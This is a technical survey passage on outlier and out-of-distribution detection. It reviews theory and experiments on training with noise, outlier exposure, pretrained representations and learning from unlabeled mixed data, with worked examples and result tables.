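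| Noise only | beyond 1.96 on either side | 52% | 52% |

The second problem concerns the function that the network has to learn. If a share s of the data is in-distribution, this function is

f(x) = (s·p_in(x) − (1 − s)·h(x)) / (s·p_in(x) + (1 − s)·h(x)),

which is 1 where only in-distribution inputs occur and −1 where only outliers do. With h = p_known, it is undefined wherever neither occurs, as p(in|x) is. It also jumps from −1 to 1 where the two supports touch without overlapping, even if both densities fall smoothly to zero there. In one of the paper's examples, p_known is a triangle on the interval from 0 to ½ and p_in is a triangle from ½ to 1.

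A ReLU network computes a continuous function, and any continuous function differs from f by at least 1 somewhere near the jump (Proposition 1). Theorem 1 bounds the network's excess error by a constant times a power of this difference, plus a small term, so the bound is not useful when the difference is 1 or more.

But an uninformative upper bound does not show that learning is hard. In the example, a cut-off at ½ makes no errors, and a small network can represent it. The jump obstructs this method of proof, but it may not make learning harder.

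Adding noise changes h to w·p_known + (1 − w), where w is the share of known outliers among the training outliers. The denominator of f is then at least (1 − s)(1 − w) everywhere, so f is defined at every input and is as smooth as the two densities (Proposition 2). In the example with s = w = ½, f rises from −1 at ½ through 0 at 0.53 to 0.78 at 0.75. But the best detector now rejects a strip of width 1/32 at each end of the in-distribution interval, and 1.6% of in-distribution inputs fall in those strips.

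### The convergence rate

Theorem 2 of Lau and colleagues concerns a network that minimises the average loss on in-distribution data, known outliers and noise. With high probability, its excess error is at most a constant times

(log⁴ n / n)^(α(q+1) / (d + α(q+2))),

where n is the size of the smallest of the three samples. The constant α measures how smooth f is, and α = 1 means that f has a limited slope. The constant q describes how rarely inputs fall near the boundary: the share of inputs where f lies between −t and t is at most a constant times t^q. The proof separates the error from approximating f with a network of limited size from the error due to finite samples, and chooses the size that balances them. Standard sampling results don't apply directly, because the known outliers and the noise arrive as two separate samples, so the paper proves its own versions.

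For α = q = 1, the exponent is 2/(d + 3). Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound takes about 6 times as much data in 2 dimensions, 4,096 times as much in 21, and about 2 × 10^18 times as much in 119. The experiments include a thyroid dataset with 21 dimensions and network-traffic data with 119. According to Lau and colleagues, this rate matches the best possible for functions this smooth, so a better analysis would not remove the dependence on d. A faster rate would need further assumptions about the data.

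More noise is easy to generate, but n is the size of the smallest sample, which is usually the known outliers. The full bound in the appendix multiplies each sample's main term by that sample's weight in the objective, so giving scarce known outliers a small weight reduces their effect on the bound.

The guarantee also covers only errors on known outliers and noise, and new kinds of test outliers may lie where neither is common. A companion bound limits the volume of the region where the learned detector disagrees with the best one, but volume is a poor measure of error in high dimensions. In the cube example with d = 100, a detector that accepts a cube of side 0.87 disagrees with the right one on less than a millionth of the volume, yet it accepts every outlier between that cube and the smaller, correct one.

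The theorem doesn't cover the networks used in the experiments. For the network-traffic data, it requires a width of more than 10^51, while Lau and colleagues used 678. It also requires at least 18 layers. When they trained networks with 8 or 17 hidden layers, the scores were no better than random, so they used shallow networks.

### Results on kinds of outlier absent from training

Lau and colleagues ran experiments on five datasets: network traffic, two sets of medical records, photographs of manufactured items and harmful text. They first converted the photographs and text into vectors with pre-trained networks. They then generated one noise sample for each real training input, or three for each input in the text dataset.

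The table shows the AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) of a plain binary classifier, averaged over three runs. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and AUPR averages it over all detection rates. A random score gets an AUPR equal to the fraction of outliers in the test data.

| Outliers | In training? | Random score | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
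| Denial-of-service attacks | No | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Probing attacks | No | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Remote-access attacks | No | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Privilege-escalation attacks | Yes | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Overactive thyroid | No | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Subnormal thyroid | Yes | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Abnormal heartbeats | No | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The paper's text names remote access as the known attack, but its tables name privilege escalation, which fits the scores better. Without noise, the classifier ranked denial-of-service and probing attacks worse than a random score would. Across all five collections, noise improved the results on 19 of 24 unseen kinds of outlier and 5 of 7 known kinds. The thyroid gains are less certain because the scores without noise had standard deviations of about 0.4 between runs.

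The benefit depended on the method. DROCC, a similar classifier that already generates its own outliers, improved on 19 of the 24 unseen kinds. DeepSAD, which first trains a network to reconstruct its inputs, improved on only 9 of them.

An experiment that varied the amount of noise casts doubt on coverage as the explanation. With about 70 noise samples for 70,000 real inputs, the plain classifier's AUPR was 0.74 on denial-of-service attacks, 0.65 on probing and 0.60 on remote access. Using a thousand times as much noise added little to the overall gain. Seventy points cannot cover a 119-dimensional space. More likely, a few points far from the data are enough to change how the network extrapolates, so that it treats empty regions as outlying by default. With 20 times as many noise samples as real inputs, AUPR fell to 0.30 on the known attack and 0.50 on probing.

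Lau and colleagues say that their noise does not resemble unseen outliers. Their detectors were usually perfect on validation data containing in-distribution inputs, known outliers and noise, but could do badly on unseen kinds of outliers, especially with harmful text. A builder therefore can't use noise to estimate how many real outliers a detector will miss.

### Uniform outliers in a learned representation

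A detector can also measure density in a trained network's internal representation instead of in pixel space. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) defends density scores and proves that thresholding the in-distribution density p_in gives the highest possible AUROC if outliers are uniform over the space.

The proof starts from the likelihood ratio p_out/p_in. Ranking inputs by p_in is optimal if this ratio depends only on p_in, which means that inputs with the same p_in also have the same p_out, and if it falls as p_in rises. Uniform outliers meet both conditions, but so do some others. If P_in is N(0,1) and outliers come from N(0,2²), the ratio rises with distance from zero while p_in falls, so density is again the best score.

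Whether the condition holds depends on how we describe the inputs. Suppose in-distribution inputs have density 2x on the interval from 0 to 1, so the density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.6 at x = 0.3. If we describe the same inputs by z = x⁴, the densities at those two points become about 0.6 and 5.6, and their order reverses. The likelihood ratio between the in-distribution and outlier densities doesn't change, because the new description rescales both by the same factor at each point.

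Järve and colleagues hypothesise that some transformation always makes the outliers uniform, and leave the proof to future work. On the number line, replacing each x with the share of outliers below it makes the outliers uniform between 0 and 1. The in-distribution density after this transformation is p_in(x)/p_out(x), the inverse of the likelihood ratio. For distributions with densities, a similar construction works in more dimensions, one coordinate at a time. A suitable space therefore exists, but building it this way requires knowing P_out.

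In their experiments, they instead used the representation from an ordinary classifier (ResNet-18) and hoped it would be close enough. They estimated the density of the representations with a diffusion model, which learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise and can map each representation to a point in a Gaussian. One score is the estimated density of the representation, and the other is the Gaussian density at that point. The table compares the AUROCs of both scores with that of the best of six established methods that use the same classifier and no training outliers.

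| In-distribution data | Test outliers | Density | End-point density | Best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers, the density of representations had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.07 for the PixelCNN++ density of pixels. On ImageNet-200, both scores did worse than a single Gaussian fitted to the same representations (0.71 on near outliers and 0.77 on far ones). Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. This is plausible, since the diffusion model did far better than three simpler density estimators on CIFAR-10, but they did not test a larger diffusion model.

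Good results on CIFAR-10 do not show that outliers are uniform in the representation space, which has hundreds of dimensions. If outliers were uniform over a region much wider than the in-distribution data, nearly all of them would lie far from the data, as in the cube example, and a good density estimate would separate them almost perfectly. AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 on near outliers suggest that these outliers concentrate near the in-distribution data, that the density estimates are poor, or both.

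Uniformity is also not enough if the network discards the difference between outliers and in-distribution inputs. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 learns to separate trucks from the other nine classes, but its training doesn't reward separating trucks from pickups. If it gives them the same representation, any density computed from that representation will be the same for both.

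## Experiments that change which outliers are used in training

Training on outliers can lead a network to represent trucks and pickups differently, but only if telling those outliers from the in-distribution data requires some of the distinctions that separate trucks from pickups. Several groups have tested how often this happens by changing or removing the training outliers and measuring detection on kinds of outlier that never appeared in training.

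### Variety and closeness

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues trained image classifiers with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images or ImageNet-22K, and text classifiers with sentences from Wikipedia. They kept the training outliers separate from the test outliers and did not tune the method to any test set. The table gives the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as outliers at the threshold that detects 95% of outliers (90% for text), averaged over several sets of test outliers and ten runs.

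| In-distribution data | Plain classifier | With outlier exposure (OE) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 63.5% | 28.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Questions (TREC) | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 74.9% | 27.3% |

OE improved the results in every row, but some of the test outliers were random noise, on which it does especially well. For CIFAR-10, it cut false alarms from 48% to 0.5% on one kind of noise and from 43% to 12% on photographs of textures. Errors are more common on test outliers that resemble the in-distribution classes, as they were on CIFAR-10 photographs for Wan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier.

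Training on outliers also helped a model that has no classes. Hendrycks and colleagues took PixelCNN++, a density model fitted to CIFAR-10, and trained it for two more epochs with a loss that is zero only if each outlier's density is well below that of an in-distribution image. Its AUROC rose from 0.16 to 0.76 for detecting images of house numbers and from 0.52 to 0.69 for CIFAR-100. After this training, the model's output depends on where the training outliers lie as well as on p_in, as a likelihood ratio does.

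The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Most of the experiments used around 1% of the Tiny Images, and cutting this to 50,000 images made almost no difference. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but in only ten classes, and a CIFAR-100 classifier that used them as outliers hardly improved on a plain one. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUPR of 0.785 when trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, 0.851 with 30 and 0.853 with 50, and further classes added little. A plain classifier scored 0.592 and OE with Tiny Images 0.905, so ten classes gave roughly three fifths of the gain. Each added class also brings 500 images, so this experiment doesn't separate variety from number, but Yao and colleagues later varied the two separately and reached the same conclusion. The plateau near 0.85 suggests that classes from a single collection leave some outliers uncovered,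 however many are added.

Artificial outliers did worse than real ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers. They also tried a published method in which a generative network produces images near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, this method raised false alarms from 32% to 37%. Fine-tuning the same classifier with Tiny Images then lowered them to 12%.

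Training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers, as the house-number classifier that learned to reject emojis had shown. Resemblance to the in-distribution data was more useful. Detection improved significantly when the researchers processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the in-distribution text, because otherwise the network could separate the two by superficial cues. Giving extra weight to the most difficult outliers improved results on the hardest test outliers but slightly weakened detection of noise.

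### How few outliers are enough

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of training outliers to as few as one. In their main benchmark, one class of an image dataset, such as airplanes, is the in-distribution data, and the other classes are the test outliers. For ImageNet-30, each of the 30 classes takes a turn as the in-distribution class, and the training outliers come from ImageNet-22K with the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes removed.

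A standard binary classifier, trained from scratch with about 256 random outliers, did better on ImageNet-30 than the best earlier method, which used no outliers and had an average AUROC of 0.916. With all the available outliers, the classifier reached 0.977. A set of 256 outliers contains few or no examples of most kinds of object, so the classifier cannot succeed by recognising each kind.

They compared the classifier with hypersphere classification, a one-class method that tries to enclose the in-distribution data in a compact region. Its network turns an input into a list of numbers z and gives it the probability exp(−‖z‖²) of being in-distribution, so an input with ‖z‖ = 0.5 gets 0.78 and one with ‖z‖ = 2 gets 0.02. The method accepts inputs whose z lies in a ball around zero, whereas a standard classifier accepts everything on one side of a plane in its representation, however far from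 the training data. With unlimited data this difference would disappear, since both methods minimise a cross-entropy whose optimum is p(in|x). The difference affects only how a network trained on limited data treats inputs that the data do not cover.

The one-class method did better with very few outliers, but the standard classifier overtook it at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet-30 and CUB, a dataset of images of 200 bird species.

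To measure how much the choice of a single outlier matters, Liznerski and colleagues ran evolutionary searches for the images that gave the highest and lowest AUROC for each class.

| Method and data | Best single outlier | Worst single outlier |
|---|---|---|
| One-class, CIFAR-10 | 0.777 | 0.433 |
| Standard classifier, ten ImageNet classes | 0.755 | 0.263 |

On the same ten ImageNet classes, the one-class method reached an AUROC of 0.793 with its best single outlier. With the worst outliers, both methods ranked outliers worse than chance. The search optimised AUROC on the test outliers, so 0.793 is close to the most that a single image can achieve. Someone building a detector without test outliers could not find that image. A random image would usually do worse, and the one-class method needed about 32 random outliers to match its best one.

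Images with colours similar to the in-distribution photographs appeared more often among the worst outliers. This conflicts with the usual advice to choose outliers near the in-distribution data. A single such outlier gives the network information about only one part of the boundary, so the advice may hold only for large sets of outliers.

Random photographs were not always enough. When all classes but one were in-distribution, both methods needed more outliers. On MVTec-AD, where the task is to find small defects in photographs of manufactured items such as screws and bottles, adding more ImageNet photographs barely changed the result. With the full set of outliers, the one-class method scored about 0.70 and the standard classifier 0.66, while a method built on a pretrained network scored about 0.99. Photographs of cats and screws differ in so many ways that a network can learn to tell them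 apart without learning to detect scratches.

### Training on one kind of outlier

A builder who has labeled outliers often has them from a few past incidents, so they may all be of one kind. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured how this affects the detection of other kinds. They define the relative scoring bias of two detectors, with the same false-alarm limit for both, as

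ξ = (detection rate of the second) − (detection rate of the first).

If the first detector trains on in-distribution data alone and the second also trains on labeled outliers, a positive ξ means that the outliers helped. Suppose high scores indicate outliers, in-distribution scores follow N(0,1) for both detectors, and outlier scores follow N(1,1) for the first and N(3,1) for the second. At a 5% false-alarm limit, both thresholds are 1.645, the detection rates are 26% and 91%, and ξ is 0.65.

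In practice the builder estimates ξ from a labeled validation sample of n inputs, of which a share π are outliers. The estimate has two sources of error, because the threshold comes from a finite number of in-distribution scores and the detection rate from a finite number of outliers. Theorem 3 of Ye and colleagues assumes that the distribution of outlier scores and the threshold, as a function of the false-alarm limit, both change at a limited rate. An estimate within ε of the true ξ, with probability at least 1 − δ, then takes on the order of

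(1/(π²ε²)) · log(1/δ)

validation inputs. For π = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the part of the bound that depends on π² alone comes to about 5 million. This is pessimistic. The validation outliers have labels, and applying the proof's main inequality directly to them gives 1/π in place of 1/π², or about 120,000 inputs for the same part. (The theorem also divides by the rate at which the threshold can change, where its own proof calls for multiplying, since a threshold that changes quickly is harder to estimate.) In simulations the error shrank like 1/√n, as the theorem predicts.

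Like ρ and Δ, the bias can be estimated only with outliers from the distribution the detector will meet, so the estimate does not reflect kinds of outliers missing from the validation sample.

Ye and colleagues demonstrated the harm with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images. The in-distribution training data were 6,000 images of tops, and the training outliers were 600 images of another class. The baseline detector, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map tops close to a fixed point and scores an input by its distance from that point. Deep SAD does the same and also pushes the training outliers away. The table gives the share of each class detected at a 5% false-alarm limit, averaged over 100 runs.

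| Test outliers | No training outliers | Shirts | Sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

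Training on shirts made the detector much better at finding pullovers and coats and much worse at finding boots and sneakers. The average detection rate over the eight classes absent from training rose only from 38% to 40%, so looking at the average alone would miss changes of more than 60 points in both directions. Training on sneakers improved detection of footwear and bags and had little effect on the other classes.

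Ye and colleagues suggest that outliers similar to the in-distribution data change the scoring function more, and so affect other outliers unevenly. In the last column, where half of the training outliers were sneakers, the detector caught 95% of boots and still caught 69% of shirts, so it did not have to give up boots to catch shirts. When the training outliers were all shirts, nothing in training kept boots far from the tops. Trousers resemble neither training class, and adding sneakers did not restore their detection rate.

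The other two datasets in the study show the same pattern. In mobile-phone spectrum measurements, training on one narrowband attack raised detection of both narrowband attacks from almost nothing to over 90%, but lowered detection of the two wideband attacks from 99% to 38% and 50%. Training on a wideband attack did no harm, but left detection of the narrowband attacks at 6% and 3%. One-class training did not prevent the problem either. Ye and colleagues also tested the hypersphere classifier, which detected 27% of boots and 6% of trousers after training on shirts.

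Training on real examples of the test outliers can work worse than training on unrelated images. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reimagining Anomalies* with handwritten digits in seven colours. The in-distribution data consisted of red digits and the digit one in any colour. A classifier trained with handwritten letters in the same seven colours as outliers had an AUROC of 0.98. A second classifier, trained with true outliers but only blue ones, had an AUROC of 0.75. Blue digits make up a sixth of the test outliers, so if the second classifier ranked all of those correctly, its AUROC on the other five colours was about 0.70.

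The blue outliers fit two different rules equally well. One rejects every blue digit except ones, and the other rejects every digit that is neither red nor a one. Neither makes errors in training, but only the second detects a green seven. The letters rule out the first rule, even though they contain no digits, because they come in every colour.

To check what the classifiers had learned, the researchers trained a generator to alter each outlier until the detector accepted it. For the classifier trained on letters, the altered images were mostly red digits or ones. For the classifier trained on blue digits, the generator did not turn a cyan five or a yellow eight into anything that looked in-distribution, which suggests that the classifier had learned little about those colours.

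### Easy outliers and pretrained networks

When a few outliers are enough, the test outliers may be easy to reject, or the network may have learned to represent them differently from the in-distribution data before training on any outliers. The result with 256 outliers supports the first explanation, because those networks trained from scratch. To test the second, Liznerski and colleagues in 2022 used CLIP, a network that had already learned to match images to their captions by training on 400 million pairs.

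Their CLIP detector trains on no images from the benchmark and needs only the name of the in-distribution class. It measures the similarity of a test image to two texts, such as "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something", multiplies both similarities by 100 and converts them to probabilities with a softmax. If the similarities are 0.27 and 0.24, the probability of "something" is 5%, and the image counts as a ship. If they are 0.20 and 0.22, the probability of "something" is 88%. The table gives the detector's AUROC next to that of the classifier trained from scratch with outliers.

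| In-distribution data | From scratch, with outliers | CLIP, no further training | CLIP, fine-tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-30 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 0.841 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.733 | 0.902 | 0.946 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.947 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.984 | 0.590 | 0.960 |

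Each explanation fits some of these datasets. The ImageNet-30 outliers are easy, since even a network trained from scratch needs only a few hundred examples. On bird species, a network trained from scratch reached an AUROC of only 0.841 with the full set of training outliers, while CLIP reached 0.971 with none, so most of the success there comes from the representation. CLIP's success without training outliers did not carry over from photographs to handwritten digits, where its AUROC was 0.590, little better than guessing, until training outliers raised it to 0.960.

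Pretraining also supplies coverage that is hard to inspect. CLIP's training set of 400 million captioned images very likely contains many photographs of the objects that the benchmark treats as unfamiliar. Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge this concern and cite a test by CLIP's developers, in which removing images that overlapped with the evaluation data reduced performance only slightly on average. But other photographs of the same kinds of object remained in the training set, so the test does not show how CLIP would perform on kinds of object absent from its training.

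In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) compared ways of using training outliers when the network was pretrained on ImageNet. The task was to identify diseases in 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, with five classes. The training outliers were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of images that classifiers trained on the standard ImageNet classes tend to get wrong with high confidence. None of the three sets of test outliers appeared in training. The table gives AUROC.

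| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, top class probability | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class, no outliers | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| OE | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Sixth output for outliers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Shah treats the sixth output as an approximate upper bound, because it assumes that known, labeled outliers are available from the start. But OE and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 photographs, so the outliers cannot explain the gap. The six-output network started from the ImageNet weights, while the other two started from the finished leaf classifier, and OE used a much lower learning rate. Fine-tuning on leaves may already have weakened the features that distinguish cars and flowers. OE and an outlier class did about equally well in the more closely matched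 comparisons by Bitterwolf and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues.

The leaf classifier's representation already held much of the information needed to reject flowers. Shah scored each image by its distance to its five nearest training images in that representation. Without any training outliers, this score had an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers, compared with 0.58 for the top class probability in the paper's text and 0.415 in its table. Energy fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 0.98 for the distance score and 0.95 for the energy score. Part of the benefit of training on outliers here is therefore that the detector's output starts to reflect a distinction already present in the representation.

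Perfect detection of cars and flowers is also easier than it looks for an apple-leaf classifier. The test did not include leaves of other crops or leaves with diseases outside the five classes. Both are likely to turn up in an orchard, and ImageNet-O covers them poorly.

Experiments on text show a similar contrast. The method in *AP-OOD* can train with no outliers or with however few are available, using the same kind of loss as the hypersphere classifier. It gives an input the probability exp(−d²) of being in-distribution, where d² is a squared distance computed from the network's representations of the input's tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss averages over all examples, so 100 outliers alongside 10,000 in-distribution texts make up only about 1% of its terms, and the outliers' influence grows as more are added.

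Earlier methods averaged the token representations first, which can hide an outlier. Suppose each in-distribution text has one token near (1,1) and one near (−1,−1), and each outlier has one near (−1,1) and one near (1,−1). Both averages are close to (0,0), although no in-distribution token lies near an outlier token. *AP-OOD* learns which tokens to weight more heavily before it averages, and it can learn this without outliers.

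In 2026 tests without training outliers, *AP-OOD* accepted an average of 4.7% of outliers for a network that summarises BBC news articles, compared with 27.8% for the next best method, with both set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which differ from the training data mainly in their publisher, it accepted 12.9% and the next best method 74.2%. For a network that translates English into French, however, *AP-OOD* lowered the share of outliers accepted only from 77.1% to 70.4%. *AP-OOD* can separate most test outliers using the summariser's representation without any examples of them, but not using the translator's. Training outliers have the most room to help in cases like the translator, though they are scarce for languages with few speakers.

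## Learning from unlabeled data that mixes normal inputs and outliers

The developers of a translation system for a language with few speakers may have no outliers to train on, but once people use the system, some of their requests will be outliers. These incoming requests are wild data, with distribution P_wild = (1 − π)P_in + πP_out, where π is the fraction of outliers. The developers also have a clean sample from P_in.

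*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) showed that a builder can train a detector on wild data without first finding the outliers in it. The builder trains a classifier to separate the clean sample from the wild data, as if every wild input were an outlier, and lets it reject at most a share α of the clean inputs. With enough data, this gives the best detector for the outliers in the mixture.

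### Why the mixture leads to the same detector

Dividing the wild density by the in-distribution density gives

p_wild(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x)/p_in(x).

If π is above zero, the right-hand side rises with the likelihood ratio, so both ratios rank inputs the same way. Rejecting inputs where p_wild/p_in is large is therefore the Neyman-Pearson rule for P_out. The false-alarm limit sets the cut-off and depends only on P_in, so the builder doesn't need to know π.

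In the Gaussian example with P_in = N(0,1), P_out = N(2,1) and π = 0.1, the likelihood ratio at the cut-off of 1.645 is 3.6 and the wild ratio is 0.9 + 0.36 = 1.26. Thresholding either ratio at its value there rejects the same inputs. The method also works for outliers from N(0, 0.1²), a narrow spike that a density rule misses because each outlier looks ordinary on its own. The interval within 0.063 of zero holds 5% of the clean sample but 9.2% of the wild data, and the method detects this excess.

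The argument also works without densities. A detector with false-alarm rate F and miss rate M rejects a share

(1 − π)F + π(1 − M)

of the wild data. If two detectors have the same F, the one that rejects more wild data misses fewer outliers. Blanchard and colleagues prove this equivalence for any class of detectors in which, for every α, some best detector uses the whole false-alarm allowance. A class without this property acquires it if its detectors may also reject some inputs at random.

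Suppose π = 0.1 and a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate and detects 90% of outliers. It rejects 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 13.5% of the wild data. If a finite sample puts this figure at 12.5%, the detection rate works out at 80%, because an error of 0.01 in the rejected share becomes 0.1 after division by π. The theorem has the same factor. If a detector accepts at most e more of the wild data than necessary, and its false-alarm rate is at most α + ε, then it misses at most

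(e + (1 − π)ε)/π

more of the outliers than the best detector does. For e = ε = 0.005, this is 9.5 percentage points at π = 0.1 and over 99 points at π = 0.01.

### How much data the reduction needs

Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for m clean inputs, n wild inputs and a class of VC dimension d. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the learned detector's false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most a constant times √(d/m). (The theorem as printed has n here, but the estimate of the false-alarm rate comes from the clean sample.) Its excess miss rate is at most a constant times

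(1/π) · (√(d/m) + √(d/n)).

The guarantee holds for any outlier distribution, and no method achieves this from in-distribution data alone. In the example of the interval with a hidden gap, where all outliers are at one unknown point y, a tenth of the wild data would equal y.

Halving π doubles the bound, and offsetting this takes four times as much data. The missing labels account for part of this dependence on π. The n wild inputs include about πn outliers, which would give an error of about √(d/(πn)) if they were labeled. Without labels the bound is larger by a factor of 1/√π, so at π = 0.1 matching the labeled case takes about ten times as much data.

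The guarantee is better for precision, the share of rejected inputs that are outliers. In the example, the detector rejects 13.5% of the wild data, and outliers make up 9 of those 13.5 percentage points, a precision of 67%. The divisor in the bound on excess error in precision is the share of wild data rejected, which is at least (1 − π)α, instead of π. A small π therefore hardly affects how close the detector comes to the best precision, but it lowers the best precision itself, which would be 15% at π = 0.01 with the same error rates.

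The theorem covers a procedure that minimises the number of errors exactly, which is computationally infeasible. In their 2010 experiments, Blanchard and colleagues instead estimated both densities by placing a small Gaussian at each data point, and rejected inputs where the ratio of the estimates was high. They compared this method on 18 datasets with a detector that used only the clean density. The table gives AUROC for three of these datasets.

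| Data | Dimensions | Clean density only | Wild data, π = 0.5 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.1 | π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences (splice) | 60 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Waveforms | 21 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Heart patients | 13 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

At π = 0 the wild data is a second sample from P_in, so the classifier has nothing to learn. The heart dataset provided at most 50 wild records, so at π = 0.1 no more than five were outliers, and the clean density did better than the classifier. Wild data helped most in higher dimensions, where Blanchard and colleagues think it is least realistic to assume that outliers are spread evenly.

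Mixing some uniform noise into the wild data can protect against an outlier share π at or near zero. If the wild data contains no outliers, the result is a density detector, the same as when training against pure noise. If it does contain outliers, they outweigh the noise, but a noise share p can still add about p/π to the excess miss rate, which is 10 percentage points for p = 0.01 and π = 0.1. Adding as much noise as there was wild data raised AUROC at π = 0.1 from 0.59 to 0.78 on the heart data but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.52 on the DNA sequences, where density does not separate outliers from normal inputs well.

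### Estimating the share of outliers

The builder can train the detector without knowing π, the fraction of outliers in the wild data, but needs π to work out the detection rate. A detector that has a 5% false-alarm rate and rejects 13.5% of the wild data detects 90% of the outliers if π = 0.1 and 47.5% if π = 0.2.

Even unlimited unlabeled data may not be enough to determine the share of outliers. Suppose that 10% of the photographs sent to the CIFAR-10 classifier show pickups. The mixture would be the same if 20% were outliers, half of them pickups and half computer-generated images with the same distribution as CIFAR-10's photographs. In general, for any γ up to 1 − π, a share π + γ of outliers from the distribution (πP_out + γP_in)/(π + γ) produces the same P_wild. The same detector is best in either case, but its detection rate differs.

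To make π identifiable, Blanchard and colleagues assume that P_out is not itself a mixture that includes a positive share of P_in. Later work calls this condition irreducibility. It holds when the likelihood ratio p_out/p_in gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere in the support of P_in, because the ratio of the wild density to p_in then approaches 1 − π there. For example, N(2,1) is irreducible with respect to N(0,1), since the likelihood ratio approaches zero for very negative x. The wider distribution N(0, 2²) is not, because its density is at least half that of N(0,1) everywhere. If a tenth of the wild data came from N(0, 2²), we could conclude only that π is at least 5%, even if we knew the wild and in-distribution densities exactly.

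Any detector gives such a lower bound:

π ≥ 1 − (share of wild data accepted)/(share of clean data accepted).

The detector in the running example accepts 86.5% of the wild data and 95% of the clean data, so π is at least 8.9%. Under irreducibility, the highest lower bound over all possible detectors is π. A bound close to π requires a detector that accepts only a small region where outliers almost never fall, and that region contains few data points. The next table shows this for P_in = N(0,1), P_out = N(2,1) and π = 0.1, with 10,000 clean and 10,000 wild inputs.

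| Inputs accepted | Share of clean data accepted | Typical estimate of π | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 50% | 0.095 | 0.013 |
| below −1 | 16% | 0.099 | 0.030 |
| below −2 | 2% | 0.100 | 0.086 |

Blanchard and colleagues construct an estimator that converges to π for every irreducible P_out, but they prove that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. For any estimator and any sample size, there is a case where the average error is at least 1/6. Suppose P_out matches P_in except that it excludes one region holding a billionth of P_in's probability. This P_out is irreducible, and if all the wild data came from it, π would be 1. Yet a million wild inputs would look just like a million clean ones. Wild data can therefore provide strong evidence that outliers are present, but never that they are absent or rare.

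The same problem appears in learning from positive and unlabeled (PU) data. A hospital database might mark some records with a diagnosis, while the unmarked records include patients with and without the condition. The marked records correspond to the clean sample and the unmarked ones to the wild data. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition under which estimation is fast. A classifier is trained to separate the two samples, and there must be a threshold above which only positives score, with some fixed share of the positives above it. Dividing the share of unlabeled records above the threshold by the share of positives above it then estimates 1 − π with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The paper's upper bound on this error is inversely proportional to the share of positives above the threshold. In the Gaussian table, too, the estimate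 becomes less precise as the accepted share shrinks.

This condition seems plausible for photographs. If the outliers are pickup trucks, for example, a classifier probably scores some clear pictures of frogs higher than any pickup truck. But the builder can't verify the condition without knowing which wild inputs are outliers. If some outliers score above the threshold, the method underestimates π.

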